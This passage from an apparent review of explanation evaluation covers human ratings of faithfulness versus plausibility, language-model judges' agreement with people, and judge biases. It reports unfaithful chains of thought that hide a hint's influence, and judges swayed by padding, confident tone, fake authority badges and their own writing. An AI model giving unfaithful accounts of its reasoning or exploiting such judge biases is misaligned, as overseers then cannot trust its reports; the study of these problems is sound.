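Hint experiments measure faithfulness but not how plausible readers find an explanation. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) tested readers' impressions directly. Its participants, when they saw each response in isolation, found those with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). In the 200-explanation example, the 90 and the 80 would be about equal.

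### What a good rating predicts

If raters can recognise explanations that convey how a model works, the explanations they rate highly should help them predict its behaviour. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students worked with one model that classified film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

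In the relevant part of the experiment, students saw an input, the model's output and an explanation. They rated from 1 to 7 whether the explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". They also predicted the model's output for an altered version of the input. Hase and Bansal chose alterations that changed the output half the time, so students could not do well by always giving the same answer.

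The ratings did not predict whether students would get the answer right. A one-point increase in rating, from 4 to 5, went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for the film reviews and between −2.6 and +5.3 for the income model. These are 95 percent confidence intervals, and both include zero.

The averages for whole methods show the same pattern. One method explained an output by showing a similar case from the model's training. It had the lowest average rating for the income model, 4.20, but across both models it was the only method that clearly improved predictions about altered inputs, by 9.5 points. A composite of four methods had one of the highest ratings for the income model, 5.10, but improved overall accuracy for that model by only 0.3 points. All of these figures have wide margins of error.

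Hase and Bansal caution that their results do not rule out an association between ratings and prediction accuracy. At the upper end of their intervals, explanations rated 6 would go with predictions roughly 15 points more accurate than explanations rated 3, which would make ratings quite useful. The analysis also relates ratings to students' accuracy after they had seen the explanation rather than to their improvement, so differences in item difficulty could have hidden a real relationship. The study gives more reason to avoid assuming that ratings work than to conclude that they don't.

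*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) extended the warning to simplified tasks that stand in for real ones, such as predicting a model's output, which hardly anyone needs to do for its own sake. A method that does well on that task, or that participants say they trust and prefer, may not improve people's decisions when they use the system for its actual purpose.

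Even if explanations helped users make better decisions, that would not prove the explanations faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make fewer mistakes, even though every explanation would be wrong about what the system had relied on.

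### Explanations from a model that did not do the reasoning

Palod and colleagues compared a model's own reasoning with explanations that another model wrote afterwards. They recruited 125 high-school graduates through Prolific and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could not have solved the problems themselves but could follow an explanation. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

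The participants worked in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw R1's full reasoning, and a third saw a summary of that reasoning. For the remaining two groups, a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote explanations from the question and the answer alone. It gave one group an argument for the answer and the other arguments for and against it. Everyone who saw an explanation then said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

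| Shown with the answer | Called helpful | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Participants found the full reasoning the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer. They found the one-sided argument the most helpful, although its writer had no access to R1's reasoning. The 26.5-point gap between the two is unlikely to be due to chance. It would be about twice its standard error even if each person had given the same response to all eight problems, leaving only 25 independent observations per group.

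Participants were asked about R1's process, but they gave the highest marks to text whose writer could only guess at it. This does not show that they mistook falsehoods for facts, because an argument written afterwards can match the original reasoning. In one example from Palod and colleagues, both solve an integral by the same symmetry trick and then integrate by parts. R1's full reasoning is also long and repetitive, and it may not be faithful to what happened inside the model.

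The study provides weaker evidence about whether explanations lead people to accept wrong answers. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase it. Their figures do not support this conclusion, because false trust was highest, at 47.3 percent, in the group that saw no explanation, and between 40.9 and 43.9 percent in the others. The researchers attribute the high figure to participants' inability to tell right from wrong when they saw only an answer.

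The last column of the table gives a simpler measure. Compared with no explanation, the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, the full reasoning left it unchanged, and arguments for and against lowered it by 7 points. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the largest of these differences could be due to chance. But the one-sided argument and the full reasoning each raised acceptance of correct answers by about 14 points, which suggests that they persuaded people and that this persuasion was sometimes warranted.

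Participants accepted more answers when they called the full reasoning helpful, but their judgements were less accurate. When they called it helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and were correct 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.6 percent and 66.7 percent when they called it unhelpful. They judged the answer before rating the explanation, so "helpful" may often have meant little more than that they agreed with the answer. When shown arguments for and against, however, they were correct more often when they found the explanation helpful (64.0 percent) than when they did not (50.9 percent).

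### Whether faithful explanations look better

Ratings would be more informative if plausible explanations were usually faithful. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found some evidence that plausibility and faithfulness are correlated. They measured faithfulness with activation patching, which identifies the internal states that contribute to a model's output.

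The procedure takes three runs. The model processes an input normally, then processes an altered version that should change its answer. In the third run it processes the altered version again, but the researchers copy in one internal state from the normal run. The more this restores the original output, the more that state contributed to it. Repeating the third run for every layer and every position in the text produces a map of how much each state contributed. Yeo and colleagues made one map for the model's answer and another for its written explanation, and used the similarity between them as the faithfulness score.

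They did this for six versions of Google's Gemma 2, from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate how plausible the explanations were. Models with more plausible explanations tended to have higher faithfulness scores on both datasets they compared. They urge caution because the sample is small. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

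A correlation across models also doesn't show that a rater can use plausibility to decide which individual explanations to accept as faithful. Larger models, and models that Google had trained to follow instructions, generally scored better on both plausibility and faithfulness. That could happen even if, among the explanations of any single model, the plausible ones were no more faithful than the rest.

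The faithfulness score does not check an explanation's claims either. In one example, a model had to decide whether a sentence about two girls in a room with blue curtains implied that the curtains were red. It correctly answered no, but explained that the sentence did not give the curtains' colour. This explanation scored 0.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, well above the average for any of the six models. The answer and the explanation may have drawn on the same internal states, but the reason given was wrong.

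A positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness is not enough to make ratings a reliable measure of faithfulness. In the 200-explanation example, the correlation is 0.14, and nearly half of the approved explanations are unfaithful. In the version where only 10 percent of approved explanations are unfaithful, the correlation is 0.8.

### What experts might notice

An expert may see signs in an explanation that it is unfaithful, even if it sounds plausible. For example, a chain of thought can argue for one option and then choose another, or jump to a conclusion that none of its steps support. The expert labels in FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark for judging individual chains of thought, depend on there being enough of these signs. An explanation that is coherent throughout has none of them, and both of Claude Sonnet 4's accounts of the same debt ratio were coherent throughout.

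If the prompt in a hint experiment says that a professor favours option A, and the chain of thought arrives at A without mentioning the professor, a rater has grounds for suspicion. But the model might have chosen A anyway. The models Young tested answered 35,856 questions with hints, and the hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them, or 29 percent. Identifying those cases required running each question again without the hint, and a rater does not have that second run.

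Experts may also know something about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg overlook partial understanding when they remark that people who understood the model would not need an explanation. Someone who knows that a credit model has no access to applicants' religion can reject an explanation that cites it, without knowing how the model weighs anything else. The experts who caught a language model misreading a flipped SHAP chart had a similar advantage, because they could compare its answers with the scores it was meant to report. In both cases, the rater has information beyond the input, the output and the explanation. Giving raters such information would probably improve the validity of their scores more than choosing better-qualified raters would.

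### When plausibility is the goal

Sometimes the reader does not need to know how the model worked. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a language model for the value of 5!. The faithful explanation might be that the model had memorised the answer, which would teach the student nothing. The student needs to see that 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, whether or not the model calculated it that way. Ratings of how clear and sensible this explanation is give a rough measure of how well it teaches the student, and asking the student to work out 6! would give a better one.

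Problems arise when someone treats a plausibility score as a faithfulness score. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who uses a model to predict whether a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, since an implausible one would at least give the judge a reason to be careful.

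Herman's proposals try to keep both qualities in view. One is to write the reader's expectations into the formula that a computer uses to choose an explanation, as a penalty for disagreeing with them:

*C* × Σ (*user's expectation* − *explanation's prediction*)²,

where the sum runs over inputs and *C*, between 0 and 1, reflects how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. A developer who sets *C* to zero ignores expectations, and raising it buys agreement at the possible cost of accuracy. The advantage is that the trade is explicit. Herman acknowledges that finding out what users expect is expensive, and that any influence missing from the formula would go on biasing the result unnoticed.

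The other proposal has two stages. Developers first produce the most accurate explanation that the format allows and check it automatically against the explained model. They then simplify it for readers, whose ratings can guide the simplification. In Herman's example, developers cut a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, from 40 levels to 10 so that people can follow it. They can count how many of the model's outputs each version reproduces, so they know how much accuracy the shorter tree has lost before anyone rates how easy it is to read.

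A decision tree can be compared directly with the model it explains because the tree makes its own predictions. Comparing a written reason with the model requires a simulator, which is a person or another model that uses the reason to predict the explained model's outputs. Counterfactual simulatability is based on this idea.

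## How a language model rates explanations and how closely it matches people

An evaluator can turn an ordinary language model into a judge by giving it a prompt that contains an explanation, some context and questions about the explanation's quality. Zheng and colleagues used this method in 2023 to rate other language models' answers, and found that strong judges often agreed with people's preferences. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zheng and colleagues proposed three formats, in which the judge scores one answer, chooses the better of two, or scores an answer with a reference answer provided. In G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues also published in 2023, the judge reasons through a rubric and then fills in a structured form. According to *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), such rubrics have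 brought judges' ratings closer to people's.

### From prompt to score

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues published a complete prompt from XAI-Arena, in which the judge plays an end user with no technical background. The prompt describes a telephone company's customer who, according to a simple statistical model, has a 90.4 percent probability of staying. It includes a few of the customer's details and the explanation, which lists three sets of changes that would make the model predict that the customer will leave. Each set raises the customer's total charges from 221 to more than 8,000. The judge has no access to the model, so it cannot check whether the changes would change the prediction.

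The prompt then has one question for each of eight criteria, with an instruction to consider them independently. Asking all eight in one call is cheaper than eight separate calls, but an earlier question can influence a later answer. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), judges rated explanations of why someone's request had been denied. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna rated overall quality just after rating whether the advice would work, its quality ratings separated workable advice from the rest with an AUROC of 0.94. When the researchers asked about quality alone, the AUROC fell to 0.89.

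A rating scale needs definitions for its levels. XAI-Arena's scale runs from 1 to 7 but defines only 1 (very poor), 4 (neutral) and 7 (excellent), so the judge has to decide what separates a 5 from a 6. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) defined all three levels of their scale. For example, a description counted as partially correct if it captured a component's main role but included a false claim about how the component worked.

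Pairwise choice avoids having to define what a score of 5 means. However, comparing every pair among 24 explanations takes 276 judgements, while scoring them individually takes 24, and the better explanation in a pair can still be poor.

The order of scores and reasoning in the judge's reply also matters. A language model writes from beginning to end, so written reasoning can influence a score only if it comes first, as it does in G-Eval. XAI-Arena's format puts all eight scores first, followed by a one-sentence justification for each. Unless the model reasons before it starts the reply, it chooses the scores before writing any reasoning, so the justifications deserve the same suspicion as any other account a language model gives of its own output.

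Finally, researchers can combine several ratings. Averaging over repeated calls or different models reduces random variation but leaves any error that all the ratings share, as it does with a panel of people. Khan and colleagues took the lower of the scores from GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they considered it worse to credit a false claim than to undervalue an incomplete one. For one set of descriptions, the two judges' average scores were 0.48 and 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the lower score for each description gave an average of 0.46.

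### What judges make affordable

XAI-Arena's judge produced 17,252 records with eight ratings each. Human raters would have cost about £18,700 for the same set at the study's own rate. The judge would cost about $170 at one cent per call, or about $1,700 at ten cents. Its calls can also run in parallel and require no recruitment or consent forms.

Using a language model as the judge makes it practical to repeat an entire study. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues reran all 9,988 text-only prompts with two other judges, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. Few researchers could afford to do the same with two more groups of people.

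A language-model judge also receives the same rubric for every item and does not tire, but it may still apply the rubric inconsistently. XAI-Arena used a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose its most probable wording each time, but the researchers warn that repeated calls can still give different results. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) measured this variation by having three judges rate each of 24 explanations of software failures twelve times. On whether an explanation identified the problem, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast each gave the same verdict all twelve times for 92 percent of the explanations. GPT-5 mini did so for only 38 percent, close to the 42 percent on which twelve different people were unanimous.

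Results can also change when a researcher switches judges. In XAI-Arena, GPT-5.4's and Claude's ratings of overall interpretability had a Spearman correlation of 0.67, but the correlation was only 0.18 between GPT-5.4 and Mistral and −0.02 between Claude and Mistral. A rubric that one model applies consistently therefore may not measure the same thing when another model applies it.

### XAI-Arena's comparison with people

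In the main XAI-Arena study, GPT-5.4 rated five explanation methods: SHAP, LIME, DiCE, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. DiCE lists changes that would alter a single prediction, while the last two methods describe a model's overall behaviour. Partial dependence plots show how predictions change on average as one feature varies, and permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled. The researchers applied the methods to four types of model, trained on artificial data and on real data about breast tumours, telephone customers and Californian house prices. GPT-5.4 rated each explanation in four roles, from developer to end user.

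| Criterion | Question to the judge, in brief | Mean rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | How clearly is it presented? | 5.70 |
| Perceived simplicity | How intuitive is it to understand? | 5.03 |
| Interpretability | How understandable is it overall? | 4.82 |
| Faithfulness | How closely does it reflect the model's real reasoning? | 4.23 |
| Task adequacy | Does it give enough information to judge the prediction? | 4.09 |
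| Trust calibration | Does it help you trust the model neither too much nor too little? | 3.77 |
| Transparency | How clearly does it reveal the model's inner workings? | 3.03 |
| Actionability | How much would it help you take the right next step? | 2.89 |

No method led on every criterion. For example, DiCE received the highest ratings for clarity and actionability, and permutation importance received the highest for simplicity. The rater's role strongly affected ratings on some criteria. GPT-5.4 rated simplicity 1.84 points lower as an end user than as a developer, a difference in the expected direction.

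To compare the judge with people, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues used the four text-only explanations that their 48 participants had rated, one SHAP and one DiCE explanation for each of two models. They averaged the human ratings over participants and the judge's over roles, which gave 32 pairs of averages, one for each explanation on each criterion. The Spearman correlation between the human and judge averages was 0.693. The judge's averages were 0.26 points higher overall and typically differed from the human averages by 0.87 points.

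The correlation looks strong, but it combines two kinds of agreement. People and the judge may both rate these explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, and they may agree on which of the four is clearest. Only the second helps in choosing between explanations, but a correlation over all 32 points can be high without it.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the scores for each of the eight criteria form a separate band, and that people and the judge put the bands in the same order. The ranks from 1 to 32 have a variance of 85.25, of which 84 comes from differences between bands and 1.25 from differences within them. If the judge ordered the four explanations within each band at random, the expected correlation would be 84 / 85.25 = 0.985. If it reversed the human order within every band, the correlation would be (84 − 1.25) / 85.25 = 0.971.

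The real scores overlap, and 0.693 is well below either figure, so the participants and the judge matched less closely than this, even on the criteria. But a figure near 0.693 could occur whether or not the judge can tell a better explanation from a worse one.

Correlations within a single criterion address that question directly, but each is based on only four points. They range from −0.894 for actionability to 1.00 for simplicity and transparency, with clarity at 0.39. Two random orderings of four items would match perfectly one time in 24. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these results exploratory.

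The actionability correlation of −0.894 nevertheless suggests a specific disagreement. With four items, that value arises only when one side gives two pairs of tied scores and the other ranks both items in the lower pair above both in the higher pair. The obvious pairs are the two SHAP and the two DiCE explanations. In the main study, GPT-5.4 rated DiCE 0.40 points higher than SHAP for actionability. If it did the same here, the participants must have found the SHAP lists more helpful for deciding what to do next. They may have doubted the value of changes like those in the published prompt, where total charges rise almost fortyfold.

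The comparison does not test whether GPT-5.4, in each of its four roles, rates explanations as people in that role would. The participants were members of the public, and the researchers compared their ratings with an average that included GPT-5.4's ratings as a developer and a data scientist. Testing the developer role, for example, would require ratings from real developers.

### Agreement when there is a reference answer

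Khan and colleagues found much closer agreement in a task with correct answers. They studied circuits, the parts of a neural network that together carry out a particular behaviour. Other researchers had trained 84 small networks to follow known programs, so Khan and colleagues could work out what each component did. They had language models investigate and describe the components. Two judges then rated each description against the correct one, and two graduate students rated the same descriptions using the same rubric.

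The kappa between the students and the judges was 0.75 for 110 descriptions of components and 0.86 for 62 descriptions of what a whole circuit did. The students' agreement with each other was only a little higher, at 0.80 and 0.96.

The students and judges also rated plans for experiments, deciding whether each would test the hypothesis behind it. They had no correct plan to compare these with. Kappa fell to 0.48 between students and judges and to 0.46 between the two students. Since the raters and judges were the same, the drop must come from the task. Khan and colleagues decided against using the judges' scores for plans as an official measure.

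Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, also gave judges a reference explanation. They asked language models to explain how written background information would affect the forecast for a series of numbers, and then to make the forecast. In one task, the explanation had to recognise that zeros during maintenance periods were not evidence of the normal level. The researchers wrote a reference explanation for each task and had five people check it. Three language-model judges then looked for its main points in the model's explanation. The judges agreed with human raters in 91.7 to 93.3 percent of cases, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.84.

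A judge's reference can come from software instead of a person. In *SimXAI* (2026), a chatbot used explanation tools to answer questions about a model, and a judge checked its answers against the tools' output. The judge agreed with human annotators about 90 percent of the time, but only 76.6 percent of the time on whether questions about heart-rate predictions depended on earlier parts of the conversation. These percentages do not correct for chance agreement.

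### A favourable result that depends on the sample

Porbeck and colleagues reported good agreement between language-model judges and people on explanations of why a program had failed. Twelve people, mostly graduate students in computer science, read a short description of each fault's true cause and then passed or failed explanations on four criteria. The researchers concluded that model judges are a reliable proxy for people on the first three criteria in the table below, but not on brevity. The table also gives the accuracy of a judge that passes every explanation.

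| Criterion | Pass everything | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Grok-4.1-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 81.6% | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| Explains the causal chain clearly | 78.1% | 70.8% | 75.3% | 76.7% |
| Suggests concrete next steps | 90.3% | 84.7% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Is brief | 58.3% | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.6% |

On the first three criteria, no judge agreed with people more often than a rule of passing everything would have. Grok equalled that rule for next steps because it passed everything. Kappas calculated from these figures and the judges' pass rates lie between −0.02 and 0.16, which is close to chance.

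The judges had little opportunity to do better. The published consistency figures imply that at least half of the participants passed each explanation on each of these three criteria, so a judge could best match individual participants' verdicts by passing everything. Because the sample contains no explanations that most participants considered bad on these criteria, it cannot show whether a judge would recognise one.

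### Where judges and people diverge

The human-rights study by Namazov and colleagues gives the clearest unfavourable result for language-model judges. It tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, on the 30 sets of passages that one of the lawyers had assessed. It used the same two questions: whether the passages supported the finding of a violation, and whether they were enough to infer it.

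With instructions alone, kappa ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. The highest value, Llama's on whether the passages were enough, had a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. Giving the judges examples of the lawyer's verdicts on other cases raised Gemma's kappa on that question from −0.03 to 0.20 but lowered Llama's from 0.40 to 0.30. These judges date from 2024 and are much weaker than GPT-5.4, so newer ones might do better.

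Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, found no significant agreement between language-model judges and human raters either. They studied quantisation, which shrinks a language model by storing its learned numbers less precisely. Forty-eight native English speakers rated explanations from original and quantised versions of the same models for trustworthiness and coherence. The raters preferred the original models' explanations by up to 8.5 percent. The judges did not reliably reproduce this preference, and some of their correlations with the human ratings were negative.

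The highest correlation between a judge and people was 0.498, with a p-value of 0.100. These figures imply about 12 data points, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.8. The study therefore gives no evidence that the judges matched people, but a fairly strong match is still possible. Two of the judges agreed closely with each other, but that doesn't show that they agreed with people.

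In the iris study by Wang, Li and colleagues, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model predicted the species of an iris from an explanation, then rated that explanation on five statements. Some statements concerned the reader's own experience, such as whether they trusted the explanation to guide their decision. The researchers concluded that language-model judges could assess explanations effectively on such statements but were not yet ready to replace people. It is unclear what a model's rating of its own trust measures, because its decision has no consequences.

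Even a criterion that sounds factual, such as faithfulness, can leave room for interpretation. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared human and language-model ratings of whether an interpretation was faithful to what a speaker had said, rather than to a model's process. The language model gave lower scores to inferences that went beyond the speaker's literal words, even when people considered them correct. It also gave top scores to some responses that repeated the speaker's topic without interpreting it.

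### What separates the two groups

The most likely reason for the difference is that a judge given the correct description of a component only has to check whether the proposed description means the same thing. When rating whether a passage is sufficient or an explanation is trustworthy, the judge has no reference answer and must apply its own standard, which may differ from the one people use.

How well people agree with each other also depends on the question, as ACORN's ratings showed. When people disagree, no judge can match them all. Such disagreement is unlikely to fully explain why judges' ratings differ from people's, because the participants in the quantisation study agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 for written explanations and 0.64 for counterfactual ones).

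How much the explanations vary in quality also matters. The descriptions of circuits ranged from correct to plainly wrong, whereas the explanations from original and shrunken models differed only slightly. Both people and judges find it hard to rank explanations consistently when the differences are small. A judge that reliably rejects wrong descriptions may therefore be useless for choosing between two good ones.

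These studies also differ in their judges, subjects and measures of agreement, so they don't show exactly how much each of these factors matters. The comparison within the circuit study is the strongest evidence, because the same people and judges rated both kinds of item. Even there, the plans may have been harder to assess for reasons other than the missing reference.

### A judge that copies the panel

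A judge's agreement with people is evidence that the judge is valid only if the people's own ratings are valid. In the earlier example of 200 explanations, half of them faithful, a panel approved everything plausible. A language-model judge that gave the same verdict as the panel every time would have a kappa of 1 with the panel, and a validation study would find it an excellent substitute for human raters. But it would be right about faithfulness for only 55 percent of the explanations, made up of the 90 faithful ones it approves and the 20 unfaithful ones it rejects.

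Suppose another judge can run intervention tests and correctly identifies every faithful explanation. It agrees with the panel on the same 110 explanations, so its agreement is 55 percent and its kappa is 0.10. A researcher who selected judges by their agreement with people would reject this perfect judge and keep the one that copies the panel.

High agreement with an inaccurate panel limits how accurate a judge can be. When each verdict is yes or no, a judge that disagrees with the panel is right only if the panel is wrong. This panel is right about faithfulness 55 percent of the time, so a judge that agrees with it 90 percent of the time has an accuracy between 45 percent, if all its disagreements are mistakes, and 65 percent, if they all correct the panel. If the panel were right 95 percent of the time, the same agreement would guarantee an accuracy of at least 85 percent.

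A language-model judge can make the same mistakes as people without copying them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tests models that judge answers to questions about images. It keeps the answers the same and changes the explanations beside them. The explanations affected the verdicts, by amounts that varied with the judge and dataset. If the same persuasive text sways people, these errors will increase the judges' agreement with human raters.

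None of this is a problem when human opinion is the standard, such as when a lender wants to know whether customers find a letter clear. A judge that predicts people's ratings well is valid for that purpose, as long as the people in the validation study resemble the intended readers.

When a judge compares an explanation with a reference, what the result shows about the model depends largely on what the reference describes. In the circuit study, the references came from the programs the networks had learned to follow, so a judge that compares descriptions with them accurately is checking claims about the mechanism. Ashok and colleagues' references describe how background information should affect a forecast, so their judges could correctly approve an explanation that did not match what the model then did. Smaller models in particular often explained the effect correctly but failed to improve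 their forecast by the required 50 percent over one made without the information. Some may have used the information badly rather than ignored it, but the judges' approval could not distinguish between the two.

Researchers can also check a judge's scores against how well the explanations work in use. Porbeck and colleagues gave explanations to a language model that had to repair faulty programs. They scored each explanation out of six, with a judge deciding four of the points and automatic checks the other two. In one set of trials with DeepSeek-V3.2, the repaired program passed the previously failing test 89.1 percent of the time with explanations from the top quarter of scores, 34.1 percent with those from the bottom quarter, and 50 percent without an explanation.

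This is better evidence than the study's agreement figures that the scores track usefulness. However, some faults may be easier both to explain and to repair, which could account for some of the gap. The same model also wrote the explanations, judged them and attempted the repairs, so the scores may partly reflect how easily that model can use an explanation.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* avoids the second difficulty by checking judges' ratings against an automatic test of whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request approved. For ratings of whether the advice would work, the AUROC was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Google's Gemma-4-31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. Leaving out each judge's ratings of its own explanations changed these figures by no more than 0.005.

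## Biases of language-model judges

A judge is biased when something other than the quality it should rate shifts its verdicts in one direction. Researchers can detect this by varying one irrelevant feature, such as the order of two explanations, and checking whether the verdicts change. In most recent experiments of this kind, judges rated chatbot answers or summaries. These experiments show which biases to look for, but the biases may be larger or smaller when a judge rates explanations.

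### Order of presentation

A judge that compares two texts may favour the first or the second because of its position. Researchers measure this position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Ties aside, a judge without this bias picks the first text half the time, so the distance from 50 percent gives the size of the bias.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on a standard set of comparisons between chatbot answers. The distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. Larger and newer models usually did better. The distance was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, although the researchers had switched off GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning.

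The order in which a judge sees two texts affects its verdict more when the choice is difficult. Swapping the order changed the verdict on a median of 9 percent of pairs, which rose to 17 percent on a harder set of questions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports that the bias is strongest when the two texts are close in quality, as two competent explanations often are.

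The same judge can also show different position biases on different material. In *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of them and whichever came first on one. Norman and colleagues had measured a bias of 4.1 points for that model. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

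The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the cost and leaves no winner for the pairs where order decided the outcome. Randomising the order is cheaper, but it only turns the bias into random error.

### Length

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer text regardless of its content. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that the difference in length between two answers had a correlation below 0.011 with each judge's verdict. They contrast this with studies from 2023, in which length and style accounted for 20 to 40 percent of the variance. But they used only one prompt, and they warn against concluding that the problem has gone away. The correlation also doesn't separate length from quality, so if a judge rewarded length but the longer answers were worse, the two effects could cancel out.

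Padding a text avoids that difficulty. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) added redundant sentences to one summary in each pair of nearly equivalent summaries. Five open-weight judges then favoured the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points more than before the addition. These judges have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so padding may affect stronger models less.

Evaluators can require all explanations to be about the same length, or adjust the scores for length statistically. Either approach can overcorrect, since some explanations are longer because they contain more information.

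### Confident tone and signs of authority

When Tapwal and colleagues rewrote one summary in each pair to sound more assertive without changing its facts, verdicts also moved towards it by 4 to 11 points. They cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which language-model judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. A language-model judge could therefore prefer an overstated explanation to one in which a factor "may have" affected the output.

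To test for deference to authority, the researchers attached credible-looking but meaningless badges to the summaries. Without badges, the judges picked summary 1 in 46 to 55 percent of 1,000 pairs. With badges, Google's Gemma 2 picked it 96 percent of the time and Mistral 7B every time, while Qwen 2.5's rate fell from 46 to 23 percent. Labels that identified one summary as the work of a language model also shifted the judges' choices, but swapping the labels did not reverse the shift. The labels clearly affected the judges' choices, but the results do not show that the judges consistently deferred to them.

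Evaluators can remove badges and names before a judge sees the text, but a confident tone is harder to remove because rewriting a sentence may change what it claims. Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency strengthened their bias toward the confident summary, which gained 8 to 14 points.

An evidence-first procedure reduced the confident summary's gain to at most 2 points. The judge wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, scored the summaries from those notes alone, and only then gave a verdict. Judges using this procedure declared a tie on 82 to 94 percent of unlabelled pairs, which seems right, since two human annotators called more than 90 percent of a sample ties. But the pairs were too similar to test whether such a cautious judge would notice a small difference in quality.

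### The judge's own writing

A language-model judge may favour explanations that it or a related model wrote. Counting how often it picks its own text does not by itself show this bias, because its text may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior one from another model.

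*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. The effect remained after the study controlled for position and for how generously each judge scored overall.

Other studies found less self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference overall among ten judges after accounting for the quality of the work, though the judges varied widely. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found modest leniency towards models from the judge's own family across 7,489 decisions by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, excluding judges' ratings of their own explanations barely changed the judges' accuracy.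 Self-preference seems to depend on the judge and the task, so evaluators have to check for it each time.

Hiding the writer's name probably does little to reduce the bias. In the medical study, revealing the names slightly reduced it, by about 8 percent. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes evidence that judges favour text that is predictable to them, which would include text in their own style, with or without a name. A judge from another company may still be biased, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a finding that judges also favour models that behave like them.

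### Prompt wording

Two evaluators using the same model and criteria can get different scores because they worded the prompt differently. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models with five kinds of judging prompt on tasks such as recognising harmful advice. The best prompt depended heavily on the model. The models date from around the time of GPT-4o, and one person supplied the correct verdicts, so the study is better evidence that wording matters than of how much it matters now.

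Small changes in a question's wording can also affect a model's answer. The review of reward modelling describes logically equivalent mathematical comparisons in which models' answers shifted towards whichever word the question used, such as "more" or "less". An evaluator could check for this by asking both which explanation is clearer and which is less clear.

A more general remedy is to test several prompt wordings on explanations of known quality and report how much the results vary. Reporting only the results from the best wording would make the judge look more accurate than it is. The best prompt differs between models, so evaluators also have to repeat the test when they change judges.

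### Biases that people share

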